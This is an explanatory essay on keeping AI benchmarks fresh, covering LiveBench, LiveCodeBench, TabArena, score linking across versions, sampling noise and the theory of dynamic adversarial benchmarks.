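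1. Replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole set turns over in about six months.
2. Retire the oldest tasks and those that current models find easiest.
3. Keep new questions private for a month before publishing them.

To limit the cost, they planned to keep only the best or most popular 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard, so each update would require running at most 50 models on about 200 questions. Programs generate many of the tasks, such as logic puzzles and abstracts with inserted typing errors, so new questions are easy to produce. But a developer can train a model on the same kind of puzzle without seeing the next batch, as Chollet and colleagues believe happened with ARC.

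After two updates, White and colleagues reported that the rank correlation between successive versions was above 0.997. This is weak evidence that fresh questions rank models the same way as old ones, because most of the questions stayed the same. The first update added 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000. A better test would compare the models' order on the new questions alone with their order on the retired ones.

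LiveBench launched in 2024 with six categories and 18 tasks. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record-breaking results, lists seven categories and 21 datasets, and repeats the rule that a sixth of the questions are replaced each month. The additions show that the maintainers continued to work on the benchmark, but not that they have kept to the monthly schedule.

Version records matter more when a benchmark changes often. In June 2024, LiveBench (2024) removed a reasoning task because ambiguous handling of answers had produced misleading results. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a separate program for running the benchmark, lets users specify a release by date, but includes a warning that a new type of task might break the scoring code.

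### LiveCodeBench dates its problems

LiveCodeBench collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It keeps old problems and labels each one with a date, so someone testing a model can count only the problems that appeared after the model's training data ended.

Comparing a model's scores on problems published in different months can also reveal contamination. DeepSeek's coding models did worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, while GPT-4o's scores fell after its own training cutoff in late 2023. Harder problems on the site could explain a drop at a single date, but they don't as easily explain why different models' scores drop at different dates, each near that model's own cutoff. The same models' scores on AtCoder changed much more smoothly, so the amount of leakage may differ between sites.

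A date filter has weaknesses even when the problems are new. A developer's stated cutoff may cover only the first stage of training, and later stages may use newer data. New contest problems can also resemble older ones.

The greater weakness is that someone has to keep adding problems. LiveCodeBench grew from 400 problems in its first release to 1,055 in its sixth, whose newest problems date from April 2025. According to systems-analysis.ru, the official repository listed no later release on 10 July 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests models, labels its LiveCodeBench page "Archived Benchmark". Yet *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still describes LiveCodeBench as continuously updated and uses the sixth release. The date filter would now leave no problems for testing a model whose training data runs to the end of 2025.

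### TabArena and the cost of retraining

*TabArena* (2025) is a self-described "living benchmark" for machine learning on small and medium-sized tables. Its first version compares 16 models on 51 datasets selected from 1,053. The team shares its code and detailed results so that others can test new models under the same conditions, and intends to keep developing the benchmark with help from researchers in the field.

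TabArena needs new test data less than LiveBench does, because an old table remains a fair test for a method that learns only from the training rows it receives. Adding new models and correcting poor choices of data are more urgent.

Replacing the data also takes far more computing. A language model only has to answer the new questions, but most tabular methods must train on each new dataset. The first version of TabArena took about 25 million runs and 15 years of computing time, an average of roughly half a million runs and three and a half months for each of its 51 datasets. At that scale, replacing the datasets every month would be impractical.

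### Linking scores across versions

A change in difficulty can easily look like progress. In this invented example, a benchmark has replaced all 500 of its questions. The organisers ran two reference models on both versions, but the old leader is no longer available and the new model appeared after version 1 had closed:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model A | 60% | 66% |
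| Reference model B | 70% | 76% |
| Old leader | 75% | – |
| New model | – | 80% |

Both reference models scored six points higher on version 2 than on version 1 without changing, so version 2 is about six points easier for them. The new model's score on version 2 is five points above the version 1 record, but after adjusting for this difference it is equivalent to about 74% on version 1, slightly below the old leader.

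If any two models are both right or both wrong on 85% of the questions, the linked difference of one point has a standard error of about two points. The organisers could not say which model was better, but they would know that the five-point record came mostly from the easier questions.

The method also assumes that the reference models' old scores were not inflated. Suppose leaked questions had added four points to both models' scores on version 1. Their clean scores would have been 56% and 66%, so version 2 would really be ten points easier, and the new model's 80% would be equivalent to only 70% on version 1. Contaminated reference models therefore make new models' adjusted scores too high. Good reference models are older than the first version and have fixed, downloadable weights, so that anyone can run them again.

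When scores are near 0% or 100%, the skill-and-difficulty scale from the ImageNet replication converts them between versions better than adding or subtracting a constant. Reference models should also span a wide range of ability, because a new version may be easier for weak models and harder for strong ones.

On LiveBench, the average score of models that appeared in every version fell by about 1.2% over the first two updates. White and colleagues conclude that the questions were getting harder. The fall could also mean that some models had gained from exposure to the old questions, and the overall average is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

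Without a link between the old and new versions of a benchmark, readers have to judge the models afresh. When Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard, some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report. The new tests were harder, less contaminated and measured partly different skills, so a model could have fallen for any of these reasons.

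### Noise in small batches

Benchmark updates usually add only a small number of questions. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench added 175 problems. For a model that solves 60% of problems, the standard error of its score is 3.7 percentage points on that batch and 1.5 on the full set of 1,055. If two models get the same result on 85% of the problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.9 points on the new batch.

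Evaluators do best to report both the precise score on problems that may have been in the training data and the noisy score on problems that probably were not, each with its margin of error. A large gap between the two that appears only in some models points to contamination, as it did on GSM1k, while a small gap usually means very little.

### When annotators try to defeat the latest model

Other researchers refresh benchmarks by asking people to write examples that the current best model gets wrong. Developers train new models on the enlarged dataset, and people then look for the new models' mistakes. The online platform *Dynabench* (2021) works this way. Its paper cites an earlier dataset, Adversarial NLI, which was meant to keep changing so that models would not exhaust it.

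Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models would keep improving under such a scheme. They assume that annotators can find all of a model's mistakes, which is generous. To see how the scheme works, suppose that each model is wrong on at most 1% of the data mixture it trains on:

1. The first model trains on the original data and is wrong on at most 1% of it.
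2. The second trains on a mixture of half original data and half mistakes of the first model. It can repeat at most 2% of those mistakes, because they make up half the mixture. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of the original data.
3. The third trains on equal parts of original data, the first model's mistakes and the second model's mistakes. By the same reasoning, it shares mistakes with either of the others on at most 0.09% of the original data.

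A majority vote of the three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, which is at most 0.11% of the data. In general, if each model has an error rate of ε on its own mixture, three rounds reduce the error of the vote to order ε².

Further rounds may not help. Each new set of mistakes takes up part of the mixture, so the earlier sets count for less. With 100 equal parts, a model can fail on one whole part and still be wrong on only 1% overall, so it can repeat mistakes that earlier models had corrected. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in some cases, the vote still has an error of at least ε²/8 after any number of rounds. Progress can stall after three rounds, but they do not prove that it always will.

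Their simulations on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, suggest that stalling can also happen on real data. The error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible. The simulations gave more weight to existing examples that models got wrong instead of having annotators write new ones, so they show the effect of the training scheme under simplified conditions.

Wrong labels make the problem worse because no model can reliably predict a random label. A search for mistakes therefore keeps finding the mislabelled examples, which can come to fill a large part of the data. Shirali and colleagues also describe a more complex scheme that combines several groups of models and reduces the error to order ε³, but needs nine rounds of model building instead of three.

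This result is sometimes a poor guide to other refreshed benchmarks, because it concerns whether repeated training and data collection produce better models. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from contests, regardless of what the latest model gets wrong, and uses them for testing. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect date-stamped questions to stop working after three updates.

LiveBench retires the tasks on which current models score highest. This leaves the leading models room to improve, but it can lower their scores more than other models' if they did especially well on those tasks. Retiring questions by age alone would avoid this bias, but some easy questions would stay in the test longer.
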